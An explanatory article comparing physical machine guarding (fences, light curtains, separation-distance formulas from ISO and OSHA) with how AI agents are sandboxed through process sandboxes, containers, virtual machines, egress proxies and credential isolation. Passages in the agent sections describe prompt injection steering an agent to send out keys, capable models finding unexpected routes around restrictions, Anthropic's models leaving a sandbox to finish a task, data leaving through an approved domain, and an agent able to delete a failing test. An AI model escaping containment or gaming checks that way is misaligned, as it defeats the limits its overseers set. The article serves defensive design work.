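# Physical machine guarding compared with the sandboxing of AI agents

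## What are machine guarding and agent sandboxing, and why compare them?

Machine guarding keeps people away from the dangerous parts of a machine while those parts can injure them. Factories do it with fences, gates, light beams and sensors. Agent sandboxing is a much newer practice. An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing actions and carrying them out with software tools. Sandboxing confines the agent to a restricted part of a computer system to limit the damage that a mistake or a hostile instruction can do. People use both methods when a powerful system is useful but cannot be made entirely safe. Safety engineers have spent decades documenting how physical barriers work and what they depend on, and their record provides a standard for judging digital barriers.

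An ordinary robot cell shows how machine guarding, the older practice, works. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, an explainer from the American standards body, describes an industrial robot as a reprogrammable manipulator that moves along three or more axes and is usually large, heavy and fixed in one place. Suppose one such robot welds car bodies. A steel fence surrounds it, a switch on the gate stops the arm when someone opens the gate, and a curtain of light beams covers the opening where workers load parts. The arm moves fast and with great force through a volume far larger than its base, and it makes some movements so rarely that people nearby don't expect them. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from the US workplace safety regulator, describes an accident that such a barrier is meant to prevent, in which a worker entered a robot's space while it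 was running automatically and the back end of the arm pinned the worker against a post. OSHA lists several possible causes, including perimeter guarding so poor that a person could walk in without stopping the machine.

In the second scene, a software developer asks a coding agent to repair a program, and the agent reads the project's files, edits several of them and runs commands to check its work. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes Claude Code, the company's coding agent, doing this kind of work, and gives the deletion of files the user wanted to keep as an example of the risk. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent write inside the project folder and by default blocks its access to the network. This is meant to protect the rest of the computer from damage and keep secrets from leaving it. The developer does not need to be kept at a physical distance. Anthropic says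 both restrictions are needed. With an open network, an agent under an attacker's influence could send out the keys that give access to other machines, and with open access to files, it could break out of the sandbox and reach the network anyway.

### The vocabulary of the two fields

The machine terms come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025) is a draft of the next edition of ISO 12100, the basic standard on designing safe machines. The 2010 edition stays in force until a new one replaces it. In the draft, harm means physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a swinging arm or a welding arc. The hazard zone is any space in or around the machine where a person can be exposed to a hazard. A guard is a physical barrier that provides protection, such as a fence, cover or enclosure. Other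 safeguards are protective devices, including the light curtain and the interlock (the device on the gate that keeps the machine from running while the gate is open). A hazard can exist with nobody nearby, but harm requires a person in the hazard zone, so guarding can prevent harm by keeping people out of the zone while the hazard is present.

On the computing side, a tool is software that an agent can use to do things such as run a command, search the web or write to a database. Many tools work through an API (application programming interface), a fixed set of requests that one program can make to get another to act, often on a remote computer. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system. A sandbox is a computing environment that limits which files, programs and networks the code inside it can reach. An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do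 with the access it has.

The two fields divide risk in the same way. ISO treats risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *How we contain Claude across products*, by Anthropic's engineers, divides the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. According to Anthropic, better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the potential damage grows as agents gain capability and access. A fence lowers the probability of harm by keeping people out of the reach of a machine's arm, though the arm would strike just as hard. Anthropic presents the sandbox as a limit on severity. The difference is partly a matter of classification, since keeping an agent from reaching a file also lowers the probability that the file will be harmed.

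A larger difference is what counts as harm. The ISO draft covers injury to people but not damage to property, though according to a note, the same risk assessment method can be used for property. A coding agent mostly harms files, accounts, money and other people's data, which the draft leaves out. Comparing the two therefore means applying the method of machine safety to losses the standard was not written to cover.

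### Design first, then guard, then warn

Guarding is the second choice in machine safety. ISO prescribes three steps and fixes their order.

1. Inherently safe design removes the hazard or shrinks it. A designer can widen the gap between two moving parts until a hand passes through unharmed, or narrow it until no finger fits. A motor can be too weak to crush anything. Lubrication points can sit outside the hazard zone, so that nobody has a reason to go in.
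2. Safeguarding deals with what design could not remove. Guards and protective devices belong here, along with supplementary equipment such as emergency stops.
3. Information for use covers the risk that still remains, through warnings, operating procedures and instructions on training and protective equipment.

Only the first step can eliminate a hazard. ISO orders the steps this way because experience shows that features built into the machine are likely to keep working, whereas "even well-designed safeguarding can fail or be defeated", and people may not follow instructions. ISO (2003) gave the same reason in nearly the same words, and Keyence's *3-step Method*, a page by a maker of industrial sensors, sets out the same sequence from the 2010 edition. European Union law also puts warnings last, for risks that remain after design and safeguarding. According to OSHA, this order places the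 requirements primarily on the manufacturer and on the integrator, the firm that builds the robot into a working installation, and only then on the employer, who supplies training, supervision and gloves.

This order doesn't fit agents well. Anthropic advises developers to build containment first and steer the model's behaviour second, which puts the barrier ahead of safer design. The reason seems to be that "safer design" means something weaker for agents. A motor built so that it cannot crush a finger will never crush one, whereas training only makes a harmful action less likely. Anthropic says that measures applied to the model shape what an agent tends to do but don't limit what it could do. An agent's designer probably gets closest to ISO's first step by leaving out the dangerous ability. An agent with read-only access to a database cannot delete the records, whatever instructions it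 receives, and a credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it. Because these are decisions about access, the first and second steps overlap in practice for agents.

### Three jobs of a barrier

The word "cage", a natural name for both the fence around a robot and the sandbox around an agent, covers three jobs that machine safety treats separately.

The fence keeps people out without restricting the robot, so the arm inside can run at full speed. It also works regardless of what the arm is doing. Where nobody needs to enter during normal operation, ISO prefers a fixed guard, which comes off only with tools or by breaking its fastenings.

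When a hand or other object interrupts the beams of a light curtain, the curtain signals the control system to stop the machine's dangerous movement. Unlike a fence, it doesn't physically block entry, so it depends on working sensors, working brakes and enough distance for the machine to stop before the hand reaches the hazard. ISO warns against relying on such devices alone where a machine tends to throw out parts, takes too long or an inconsistent time to stop, or cannot stop in the middle of a cycle.

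Limiting devices keep the machine within a set space. They can be hard stops in the joints or safety-rated software, and people outside the trade hardly notice them. OSHA distinguishes three volumes around a robot. The maximum space is everything the robot could reach by design, including its tool and whatever it carries. The restricted space is the part of the maximum space that limiting devices leave open to the robot. The operating space is the part the robot uses while running its program. A limiting device is independent of the robot's control program, so an error in the program does not carry the arm past the limit. OSHA draws the edge of the restricted space at the furthest point the robot can reach after the device has acted, because a heavy arm takes time to stop.

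Guards also do some of this third job. ISO lists two functions for them, preventing access and containing what the machine throws out, such as chips, liquids and broken workpieces. European Union law also requires guards to protect against ejected objects where possible. The same steel panel can therefore keep a person out and stop a flying part.

A sandbox mainly does the third job. Anthropic distinguishes supervision, which means watching what an agent does, from containment, which means limiting what it can do. Anthropic's product documentation page *Sandboxing* describes boundaries that the user sets in advance and the operating system enforces. The enforcement is therefore outside the model, just as a robot's limiting device is outside its program. OSHA's three volumes have fairly close counterparts: what the agent could do with full access to its computer, what the sandbox allows, and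 what the task requires. The blast radius corresponds to the second. If a sandbox exposes ten thousand files, the blast radius is ten thousand files, even if the agent has only ever edited one.

A sandbox does only part of the first job. Blocking network access can keep out malicious software, as Anthropic points out, but an agent has to read the material it works on, and an attacker can hide instructions there for the agent to follow, which is called prompt injection. An ordinary sandbox doesn't do the second job at all. A tripped light curtain stops the dangerous movement, whereas a sandbox blocks only the forbidden action and the agent carries on with another. Unlike a robot arm at its hard stop, an agent can look for a way around the restriction. Anthropic reports that more capable models are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought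 to write down, and that its own models have left a sandbox to complete a task.

A sandbox is like a machine fence in that its boundary stays in place whatever happens inside, but it limits what the agent inside can reach, whereas a fence limits what people outside can reach. This difference affects how each is designed. The openings in a fence are sized to the human body, which stays much the same, while those in a sandbox have to suit the agent's abilities, which change with every new model.

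A fenced robot cell and a sandbox also differ in what they contain. No person is allowed inside the cell during automatic operation. A coding agent needs something to work on, so the user puts the project in the sandbox with it, and the project may be what the user most wants to protect. Anthropic warns that an agent with write access to a project can still alter the code, and that data the agent can read can still leave wherever the sandbox permits network traffic. A robot that ruins a workpiece produces scrap, but an agent that ruins the project may have caused the harm the user wanted to prevent.

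### The known space

Physical guarding relies on the fact that harm happens near the machine. Risk assessment under ISO's draft begins with the machine's limits, including its range of movement and the room that people need around it. Designers need these limits to decide where a fence should go. The limits hold even when the controls go badly wrong. The draft adds the "self-evolving behaviour" of artificial intelligence to the possible causes of malfunction, and it treats a cybersecurity breach as a possible trigger for a hazardous event, but not as a new hazard. An intruder who takes over a welding robot's controller may make the arm swing at the worst moment, but cannot make the arm longer. The people near the machine are also more or less known, as ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the current standard for robot cells, does not apply where the public has access.

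An agent's reach depends on its permissions and connections. It acts through networks and APIs, on systems that may be far away, and sometimes through people who carry out its requests. A new credential can extend that reach in a second without visibly changing the computer the agent runs on. Judging whether a sandbox is a good barrier first requires knowing whether an agent has anything like a hazard zone, a region whose edge an engineer can find before work starts and which stays fixed until the work is done.

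## How do fences, light curtains and separation monitoring keep people safe?

A robot's restricted space is the volume its limiting devices allow it to move in. An engineer who knows this space can surround it with fences, light curtains or scanners before the robot runs. Everything inside that boundary is the safeguarded space. According to OSHA, a robot in most cases goes into a safe state automatically when a worker enters the safeguarded space.

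How far the boundary must be from the robot depends on the device. A fence can stand fairly close, but a light curtain or scanner must be far enough away for the robot to stop before a person reaches it. The cell can be smaller if something limits the robot's reach, such as the mechanical stops described in *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario*.

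### Fences and gates

A fixed fence protects people through its dimensions alone. A person can lean over a low fence or put an arm through a coarse mesh, so the height of the fence, the size of its openings and its distance from the machine depend on one another. ISO 13857, the standard for these dimensions, sets a safe distance for each size of opening. A slot that admits only a fingertip can sit within millimetres of a moving part, but a mesh that admits a whole arm has to stand 850 mm away, the standard's figure for an arm's reach up to the shoulder.

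Workers still have to get in to clear jams, change tools and make repairs, so most fences have a gate with an interlock. If the interlock only sends a stop signal, a worker can open the gate and walk in while the arm is still slowing down. Under ISO 13855, the standard on where to place safeguards, engineers therefore have to calculate how far a gate without a lock must be from the hazard zone (ISO, 2010). The alternative is guard locking, in which a bolt holds the gate shut until the dangerous movement has ended. The worker has to wait, but the gate can stand closer to the machine.

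A gate must stop the robot and keep it stopped while someone is inside. OSHA describes an accident in which a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Dirt on the reflector had been keeping the robot still. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor gave its normal signal, and the robot resumed its path and struck the worker. Where a person could still be inside, closing a gate or clearing a beam should therefore not restart the machine unless somebody also presses a reset button. A worker who could reach that button from inside might restart the robot while still within its range. The current edition of ISO 13855 includes rules for placing manual safety controls with respect to a person inside the safeguarded space.

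Some jobs, such as teaching a robot a new path, require a person to be inside the guarded area while the robot moves. The programmer then switches the robot to manual mode, which limits its speed to 250 mm per second. OSHA considers this slow enough for a person to avoid dangerous contact. The programmer also carries an enabling device, a three-position switch that lets the robot move only when held in the middle position. Letting go and squeezing hard both stop the robot, since a frightened person might do either.

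### How far away a light curtain has to be

When a hand interrupts a beam of a light curtain, the curtain needs a moment to respond, the control system needs another, and the machine then takes time to come to rest. Call the total time T. If the hand approaches at speed K, it covers a distance of K × T before the machine has stopped. The hand may also have passed some way through the curtain before it interrupted anything, because fingers fit between the beams. Adding this intrusion distance, C, gives the older form of the rule in ISO 13855:

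S = K × T + C

S is the separation distance, measured from the curtain to the nearest edge of the hazard zone.

The legal rule for mechanical power presses in the United States is simpler still. OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool* gives the minimum distance as 63 inches per second multiplied by the stopping time of the press. That is 1600 mm per second, the speed ISO uses for a person walking. A press that stops in 0.2 seconds needs its curtain at least 12.6 inches, or 320 mm, from the point where the tool closes.

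OSHA acknowledges that this rule leaves out several factors, and gives a fuller version from the American press standard:

Ds = K × (Ts + Tc + Tr + Tbm) + Dpf

Here Ts is the time the press takes to stop, Tc is the response time of the control system, and Tr is the response time of the curtain and its connection to the machine. Tbm is an allowance for brakes whose stopping time varies, and Dpf is the distance added for a hand that gets partly through the curtain undetected. Suppose the same press has a control delay of 0.02 seconds, a curtain delay of 0.02 seconds and a brake allowance of 0.03 seconds. These raise the total time from 0.2 to 0.27 seconds and the distance from 12.6 to 17 inches, an increase of more than 100 mm, before any allowance for penetration.

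Firms measure the stopping time with a device that sends the machine a stop signal during the dangerous part of its cycle and records how long the machine takes to stop. They can repeat the test at intervals to check that the distance still suits the machine's condition.

ISO published the current edition of ISO 13855 in 2024, and Germany adopted it in 2025. The general form of the rule is now:

S = K × T + D + Z

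D is the reaching distance, which is how far a part of the body can get towards the hazard without being detected. The engineer considers reaching over, through and under the detection zone, and uses the largest value. Z is the sum of extra distances that the older formula did not spell out. These allow for errors in measuring the position of the person or the machine and errors caused by nearby reflective surfaces. For moving vehicles, they also allow for low ground clearance and fading brakes.

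### Scanners and 3D cameras

A laser scanner sweeps a beam across an area, often just above the floor, and a 3D camera monitors a volume. Either can protect an unfenced space. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes a camera mounted above a robot that monitors a cylinder of space around it. The robot stops when anyone enters the cylinder. A cone above the cylinder extends the monitored volume up to the camera, because a large object held up there would otherwise hide whatever was beneath it. The cylinder ends a little above the floor so that the floor itself is not detected as an intrusion.

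DGUV assumes that a person walks at K = 1600 mm/s and that the system needs T = 0.3 s to stop the robot, so the person covers 480 mm in that time. It adds 50 mm because the camera's measurement of the person's position can be off by that much. It also adds the size of the smallest object the camera can reliably detect, since a body part may have to be completely inside the zone before the camera detects it. The table adds up these distances for three cameras, in millimetres.

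| Smallest object detected | Walking distance, K × T | Reaching distance | Position uncertainty | Supplement for object size | Separation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 480 | 388 | 50 | 55 | 973 |
| 70 | 480 | 850 | 50 | 70 | 1450 |
| 200 | 480 | 850 | 50 | 200 | 1580 |

The reaching distance accounts for 462 mm of the 477 mm increase from 973 to 1450 mm, and the object size itself accounts for the other 15 mm. A camera that can detect an object 55 mm across will typically detect an upper arm from the elbow upwards, so at most a forearm with an outstretched hand can get through unnoticed. The formula in ISO 13855 gives a reach of 12 × (55 − 40) + 208 = 388 mm for this case. A camera that detects nothing smaller than 70 mm can miss the whole arm, so the engineer has to allow 850 mm. Raising the smallest detectable size from 70 to 200 mm adds only 130 mm, because the calculation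 already includes the whole arm.

A firm buying a camera therefore mainly needs to know whether its resolution is 55 mm or finer. If the robot's hazard zone has a radius of 1 m, the protected circle covers about 12 square metres with a 55 mm camera and nearly 19 with a 70 mm one. DGUV also wants the zone to follow the shape of the hazard closely and stay out of people's natural walking path, because an oversized zone interrupts work and gives workers a reason to bypass it.

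The figures for human movement come partly from old studies, mainly of people feeding parts into machines such as presses. DGUV's research institute checked them with 20 people who assembled parts on a real turntable beside a virtual robot. Each completed two runs of 20 work cycles. The results supported the speeds the standard assumes, 1600 mm/s for walking and 2000 mm/s for reaching hands. People differed greatly in how often they entered the invisible zone. A warning area in front of the zone reduced intrusions, but a line on the floor was less effective, apparently because people could not judge where the zone was at arm height.

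Another of the institute's experiments tested how easily people could crawl under a detection zone. The 2010 edition of ISO 13855 allowed a gap of up to 300 mm between the floor and the zone. Of 43 school pupils aged 14 or over, 41 got under at that height, and 30 of those 41 also got under at 250 mm. Only one got under at 200 mm. The current edition sets the limit at 200 mm where the device is used only to detect a whole person, and accepts 300 mm only if a risk assessment shows that it is adequate.

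### Speed and separation monitoring

The distances so far are measured from the detection device to the edge of the area the robot could reach. This is safe but wasteful, because the arm may be on the far side of its cell when someone approaches. Speed and separation monitoring instead measures the distance between the person and the robot itself, and slows or stops the robot when they get too close.

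The method became standard practice through ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016 for robots that share a workspace with people. Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, a paper from NIST, the US standards institute, give an overview of the method and guidance on using it. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* sets out the formula for the protective separation distance, the smallest distance at which the robot can still stop before contact:

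Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

- Sh is the distance the person covers between the measurement and the moment the robot has stopped. If the system does not measure the person's speed, it has to assume 1600 mm/s straight towards the robot.
- Sr is the distance the robot covers towards the person during its reaction time, before the brakes take effect.
- Ss is the distance the robot covers while braking.
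- C is the intrusion distance, how far a part of the body can get into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- Zd is the uncertainty in the measured position of the person.
- Zr is the uncertainty in the position of the robot.

The light-curtain formula has no terms for the machine's own travel because its distance starts from the edge of a hazard zone that already contains every place the machine can go. Separation monitoring needs those two terms because its distance starts from the robot's arm, which may be moving towards the person.

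Suppose a robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at a constant 5 metres per second squared. These figures are illustrative, and a real installation would use the manufacturer's stopping data. The robot needs 0.4 seconds and 400 mm to brake from 2000 mm/s. From 250 mm/s, the limit for manual mode, it needs 0.05 seconds and about 6 mm. The distances below, in millimetres, include DGUV's values for an outstretched arm and for position uncertainty.

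| Term | Robot at 2000 mm/s | Robot at 250 mm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel, Sh | 1600 × 0.5 = 800 | 1600 × 0.15 = 240 |
| Robot's travel while reacting, Sr | 200 | 25 |
| Robot's braking distance, Ss | 400 | 6 |
| Intrusion distance, C | 850 | 850 |
| Uncertainty about the person, Zd | 50 | 50 |
| Uncertainty about the robot, Zr | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| Protective separation distance, Sp | 2300 | about 1170 |

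Cutting the robot's speed to an eighth roughly halves the distance. The largest reduction, 560 mm, is in how far the person travels, because a slower robot stops sooner and leaves the person less time to approach. The braking distance shrinks fastest, since it grows with the square of the speed. But the arm's reach and the position uncertainty add up to 900 mm at any speed, and the person can walk another 160 mm while the robot reacts. Even a very slow robot would therefore need more than a metre of clear space. A sensor that detected a 55 mm object would reduce this to about 600 mm, which is still too far for a person's hands and the gripper to work on the same part.

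For closer work, designers can hold the robot still while a person is near. OSHA calls this a safety-rated monitored stop. The motors stay powered, sensors check that the arm does not move, and the robot may restart by itself once the system confirms that everyone has left the space. Designers can also use power and force limiting, which allows contact but keeps it too gentle to injure anyone. OSHA reports that firms often combine this method with separation monitoring, so the robot runs fast when nobody is nearby and slows to a harmless speed when somebody approaches.

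Separation monitoring measures the distance between person and robot so that protecting people slows production less. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that engineers typically fix the robot's speed for the worst possible collision at a workplace, which lengthens every cycle even when the worker is far away. Adjusting the speed to the distance recovers that time. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* also argues for keeping the protective distance as short as possible, because unnecessary slowdowns reduce output. Its method recalculates the protective distance whenever the person or the robot moves.

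The simplest installations slow the robot when someone enters an outer zone and stop it when they enter an inner one. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes a more advanced system at NIST, in which laser scanners measure the position and velocity of anything moving near the robot. A computer calculates the required distance and signals the robot to stop or restart. In Tech Briefs' *Sound off how do collaborative robots spot human operators*, the NIST engineer Joe Falco says his demonstration used scanners at ankle height, and that the safety standards leave the choice of sensor mainly to the integrator.

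### Getting material through

A robot cell has to take in parts and send out finished goods, and a pallet interrupts a light curtain just as a person does. Separation monitoring has the same problem. *Human–Machine Differentiation* considers workspaces where the robot has to slow down each time a vehicle or another robot brings in a workpiece. Telling people from machines would avoid some of those slowdowns, but the system would then have to distinguish them correctly every time.

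The established solution for light curtains is muting, which OSHA defines as switching off a presence-sensing device during part of the robot's cycle. On a conveyor, sensors in front of the curtain detect an approaching pallet. The control system mutes the curtain only if these sensors are triggered in the order and within the time expected for a pallet, and turns it back on once the pallet is through. A well-designed opening is only slightly larger than the load, so there is little room for anyone to walk in beside it. Muting can also follow the machine's movement. On a press, for example, the curtain can be off while the tool is opening, because nothing is closing on the operator's hand.

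Blanking permanently ignores some of the beams so that a fixed support or a strip of metal can stick through the curtain. Larger objects can then pass undetected, so OSHA requires the curtain to be placed further from the hazard, depending on the number of channels blanked. Extra distance cannot compensate for muting, because a muted curtain does not detect people at all. Safety then depends on the muting sensors recognising a pallet correctly and on the curtain coming back on in time.

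### How reliable the devices have to be

A correctly placed light curtain can't protect anyone if its stop signal fails to reach the machine. According to *Towards safety4.0*, ISO 13849-1 contains the requirements for the safety-related parts of control systems on all kinds of machinery. It addresses this risk with five performance levels, from a to e. Each level corresponds to a range for the average probability per hour of a dangerous failure, meaning one that would keep the safety function from working when needed. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, recommends a default level for each function of a robot installation. The right-hand column gives examples from *The new standards for industrial robots*, an IBF Solutions article by a member of the ISO robotics committee.

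| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Default for robots |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | |
| b | 3 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | usual level for very weak robots |
| c | 1 to 3 in 1,000,000 | emergency stop |
| d | 1 in 10,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | protective stop, enabling device, speed limit in manual mode |
| e | 1 in 100,000,000 to 1 in 10,000,000 | |

At the weaker end of level d, a protective stop running day and night would fail dangerously about once in 114 years. A plant with a thousand of these functions would have almost nine such failures a year. Few of these would injure anyone, because a person would also have to enter the hazard zone before a self-test or an inspection revealed the fault.

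The protective stop, which a light curtain or gate triggers, has a stricter default than the emergency stop, the red button that a person presses. This is probably because the protective stop keeps workers safe in everyday operation, while the emergency stop is for cases where something else has already gone wrong.

To claim a performance level, a manufacturer needs evidence about how the device fails, which is hard to produce for some technologies. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation* notes that the way a device works often rules it out as a safety component, though technologies that once fell short have qualified some years later. A camera system that finds people with a neural network therefore needs evidence about how it fails as well as accurate test results. A high performance level also doesn't make up for poor placement, since a light curtain half a metre too close to a press can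 work perfectly and still let a hand reach the tool.

### The 2025 edition of the robot standard

ISO revised ISO 10218 in February 2025, for the first time since 2011. The revision incorporated the content of ISO/TS 15066, so the main robot standard now includes the rules for separation monitoring and permitted contact. In *Warning! Explicit Content*, Nelson Shea (2025), who led the ISO working group, expects ISO/TS 15066 to become a standard of its own eventually. She also stresses that a "robot cell" under the new text does not need a fence. Any installation counts as a cell if its safeguards, such as scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions, protect people from the risks.

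The earlier edition required the same level of reliability, performance level d with a particular control architecture, for almost every safety function. According to IBF Solutions, the new edition lists each function with a default level, which designers can depart from if they carry out a more thorough risk assessment. The new edition also puts very weak robots in a class with lighter requirements. Nelson Shea says the number of safety functions required for the robot itself has grown from a few to more than 20. The European Union listed both parts of the standard in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026, so a manufacturer that follows them can presume it meets the corresponding requirements of EU machinery law.

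The revision also added cybersecurity requirements. According to The Robot Report's trade article *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), they cover cybersecurity only as far as it affects the robot's safety. A modern robot's speed limits, zones and axis limits are partly software settings, so someone who changed them could invalidate a correct distance calculation without touching the fence. OSHA recommends that employers check for deliberate or accidental changes by comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from the safety settings, with those from the last inspection.

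### What the calculation takes for granted

The separation distance protects people only if four things are true of the machine and the person approaching it.

The engineer has to know the machine's reach, and the new standard requires the instruction handbook for a cell to state the limits of its range of motion. A longer gripper or a larger workpiece changes that reach and requires a new calculation. ISO (2025) does not cover the hazards of travel when a robot is mounted on a mobile platform or a driverless truck.

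These safeguards depend on people approaching no faster than the assumed speed. ISO 13855:2010 left out running, jumping and falling. BSI's *BS EN ISO 13855:2024* (2024), the British standards body's page for the current edition, confirms that the revision does too. ISO (2024) calls the standard speeds "time tested and proven in practical experience" but notes that other kinds of approach can be faster or slower. In DGUV's example, a person running at 4 metres per second would cover 1200 mm before the robot stopped, not the 480 mm calculated. The rules also apply only to people aged 14 and over, so they cannot be used to decide where to place a light curtain if small children could get near the machine.

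Engineers have to know the machine's stopping time, and it has to stay within its limit. If worn brakes lengthen it from 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, a walking person gets 160 mm closer than the engineer intended, even though every sensor still works. This is why the American press formula includes an allowance for brake wear and OSHA advises employers to keep checking stopping performance after installation.

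Finally, the machine has to be safe once it has stopped. A stopped robot arm is largely safe, but a loss of hydraulic pressure can let it drop on a worker, and a gripper that opens when the robot stops can release a heavy part. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 therefore calls for a "normal stop" function that brings the robot to rest safely, for example without letting go of its load. Where standstill is safe, the control system can stop the machine for a broken cable, a dirty sensor or a person in the doorway without first identifying the cause.

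## How are AI agents sandboxed today?

A program can calculate on its own, but to open a file, start another program or send data over a network, it has to make a request, called a system call, to the operating system. Krzyzanowski (2020) points out in *Application Sandboxing* that this is true even when an attacker controls the program. It is also true of an AI agent. The model only produces text, and an ordinary program called the agent loop turns some of that text into commands. Those commands make system calls like any others, so engineers can sandbox agents with tools that mostly predate AI agents.

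### Least privilege and complete mediation

The ideas behind those tools go back at least to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed eight design principles for securing shared computers. Least privilege means that every program and user gets only the permissions the job requires. An agent that repairs one project should get access to that project's folder and no other part of the disk. Complete mediation means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, a short commentary, calls this rule the core of access control today.

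Complete mediation requires checks to apply from the start. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that violated this requirement. The program processed material from a project folder before the user had agreed to trust it, so a malicious project's code could run before the user agreed. Anthropic fixed each flaw by delaying the processing until the user had answered.

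Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted access to depend on permission rather than exclusion, which is the reasoning behind an allowlist. If an engineer leaves a site off a list of permitted sites, the agent fails at some task and somebody notices, but a gap in a list of forbidden sites can go unnoticed until an agent uses it. Another of their principles is least common mechanism. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* explains that users should share as few parts of a system as possible, because a shared part can become an unintended channel between them.

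A safety engineer can test a light curtain by interrupting it and timing the stop. A sandbox is harder to test because it must prevent all unauthorised use, and Saltzer and Schroeder argue that proving this would require showing that the designers had anticipated every threat. Ordinary use doesn't expose the flaws either, since ordinary users don't try forbidden routes. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore recommended protection mechanisms small enough to inspect line by line. According to Cryptosmith, they also thought that "work factor", the effort an intruder needs to get past a barrier, was an idea from physical security that applied only imperfectly to computers. It is much harder to estimate how long it will take to find an unknown programming error than how long a steel door will resist a drill, and the time to find an error shrinks as people get better at searching.

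### The layers, from the inside out

The innermost layer is the process sandbox, which restricts the system calls a single program can make. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces these restrictions. On Linux, a filter called seccomp applies to a program and every further program it starts, so an agent cannot escape the restrictions by starting another program. The filter can allow a call, return an error or end the program. Krzyzanowski notes that it cannot read text that a call points to, such as a file name, so developers combine it with other mechanisms. Apple's sandbox, which also works in the kernel, can match file names against patterns. An earlier system, Janus, left the decisions to a monitoring program outside the kernel. That program had to keep its own record of open files and current folders, and conditions could change between its check and the action.

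No process sandbox can check the purpose of a permitted action. An agent with write access to the project folder can fix a faulty function or delete the test that exposes the fault, and the kernel will allow both.

A container gives a group of programs its own view of the file system and often its own network address. The host computer's kernel enforces these divisions, and ordinary containers on the same machine share that kernel, so a serious flaw in it can endanger them all. Anthropic uses gVisor, software that handles a container's system calls itself, so most never reach the host's kernel. Containers are coarser than process sandboxes. They can hide a whole folder, but the basic mechanism cannot restrict a program to reading files whose names end in ".txt".

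A virtual machine imitates a computer with its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the host. An agent that gained full administrator rights inside the virtual machine would still have to get past the hypervisor to reach the host. Anthropic counts six isolation mechanisms around the virtual machine of Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. Two of them operate outside the virtual machine's kernel and would keep working even if the agent took over that kernel. But a hypervisor handles memory, virtual disks and network packets, so it has even less information than a kernel about the agent's purpose.

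To do useful work, the agent needs some files from outside the sandbox. Mounting makes a folder on the host available inside the sandbox, and the software that shares the folder controls what the agent can do with it. Cowork offers read-only access, read and write access, and read and write access without deletion. The last option may still allow data loss, because a program that can overwrite a file can usually empty it. The software also has to follow any link before it checks a file's location, because a link inside the permitted folder could lead to a file outside it. Like the process sandbox, these checks cannot determine whether an edit is good.

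The kernel or the virtual machine's host blocks all network access by default, without examining the traffic's content. Most agents need some egress, or traffic that leaves the sandbox. Engineers route it through a proxy, a relay program that rejects any destination not on an allowlist. A simple proxy checks the address but not whose account there will receive the data. Anthropic used to think of its allowlist as a filter on destinations, but after files left Cowork through an approved domain, its engineers came to see each entry as permission to use every function at that address.

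A gateway can check the contents of a request as well as its address. Brooker's *Agent Safety is a Box* describes a design in which a cloud agent can send traffic only to a gateway, which controls the agent's tools and checks every call against written rules. One example rule permits refunds below $500, which limits the size of each refund but not the number. Another permits one refund per order, up to the purchase price, so a shop can work out the most it could lose, whatever instructions the agent receives. The gateway cannot check whether a customer deserved the money. The design also depends on well-built tools, because a permitted call could still have unexpected side effects. Brooker is an engineer at Amazon Web Services, which sells a gateway of this kind, though the argument applies to any gateway that the agent cannot bypass.

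The outermost layer keeps credentials away from the agent. With Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, a protected store for passwords and keys. The virtual machine receives a token with reduced rights for one session, which Anthropic designed to be revocable without affecting the user's own access. The host enforces the separation, and the services that accept the token enforce its limits. This prevents theft of the stored credentials but not misuse of the token, because a service may be unable to distinguish a request the user wanted from one that a prompt injection caused.

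### Anthropic's three arrangements

Anthropic combines these layers in three ways, and its account of May 2026 explains the differences largely by who uses each product.

In the chat service claude.ai, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, and nothing runs on the user's computer. The container's files last for one session. This arrangement mainly protects Anthropic's infrastructure and isolates its customers from one another, so most of the work before launch was conventional network security. It also considerably limits what users can do, because Claude cannot work directly in their folders or keep a workspace between sessions.

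Claude Code runs on the developer's own machine because a coding agent is of little use without the developer's files and commands. At first it could read freely but needed permission to write, run a command or use the network. Within weeks users were paying less attention to the prompts, and they approved nearly all of them. Anthropic then added the process sandbox, which still permits reading but sets fixed limits on writing and network access. Permission prompts fell by 84%. This is Anthropic's own figure, and it measures interruptions, not harm prevented. It suggests that fixed limits could replace a person's decision for most of the earlier prompts.

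The sandbox adds little delay, but its protection depends on a process that runs outside it with higher privileges and decides whether to restrict each command. A persuasive injected instruction or a tired user's approval can let a command run without restrictions. The sandbox also relies on users to understand the commands they approve.

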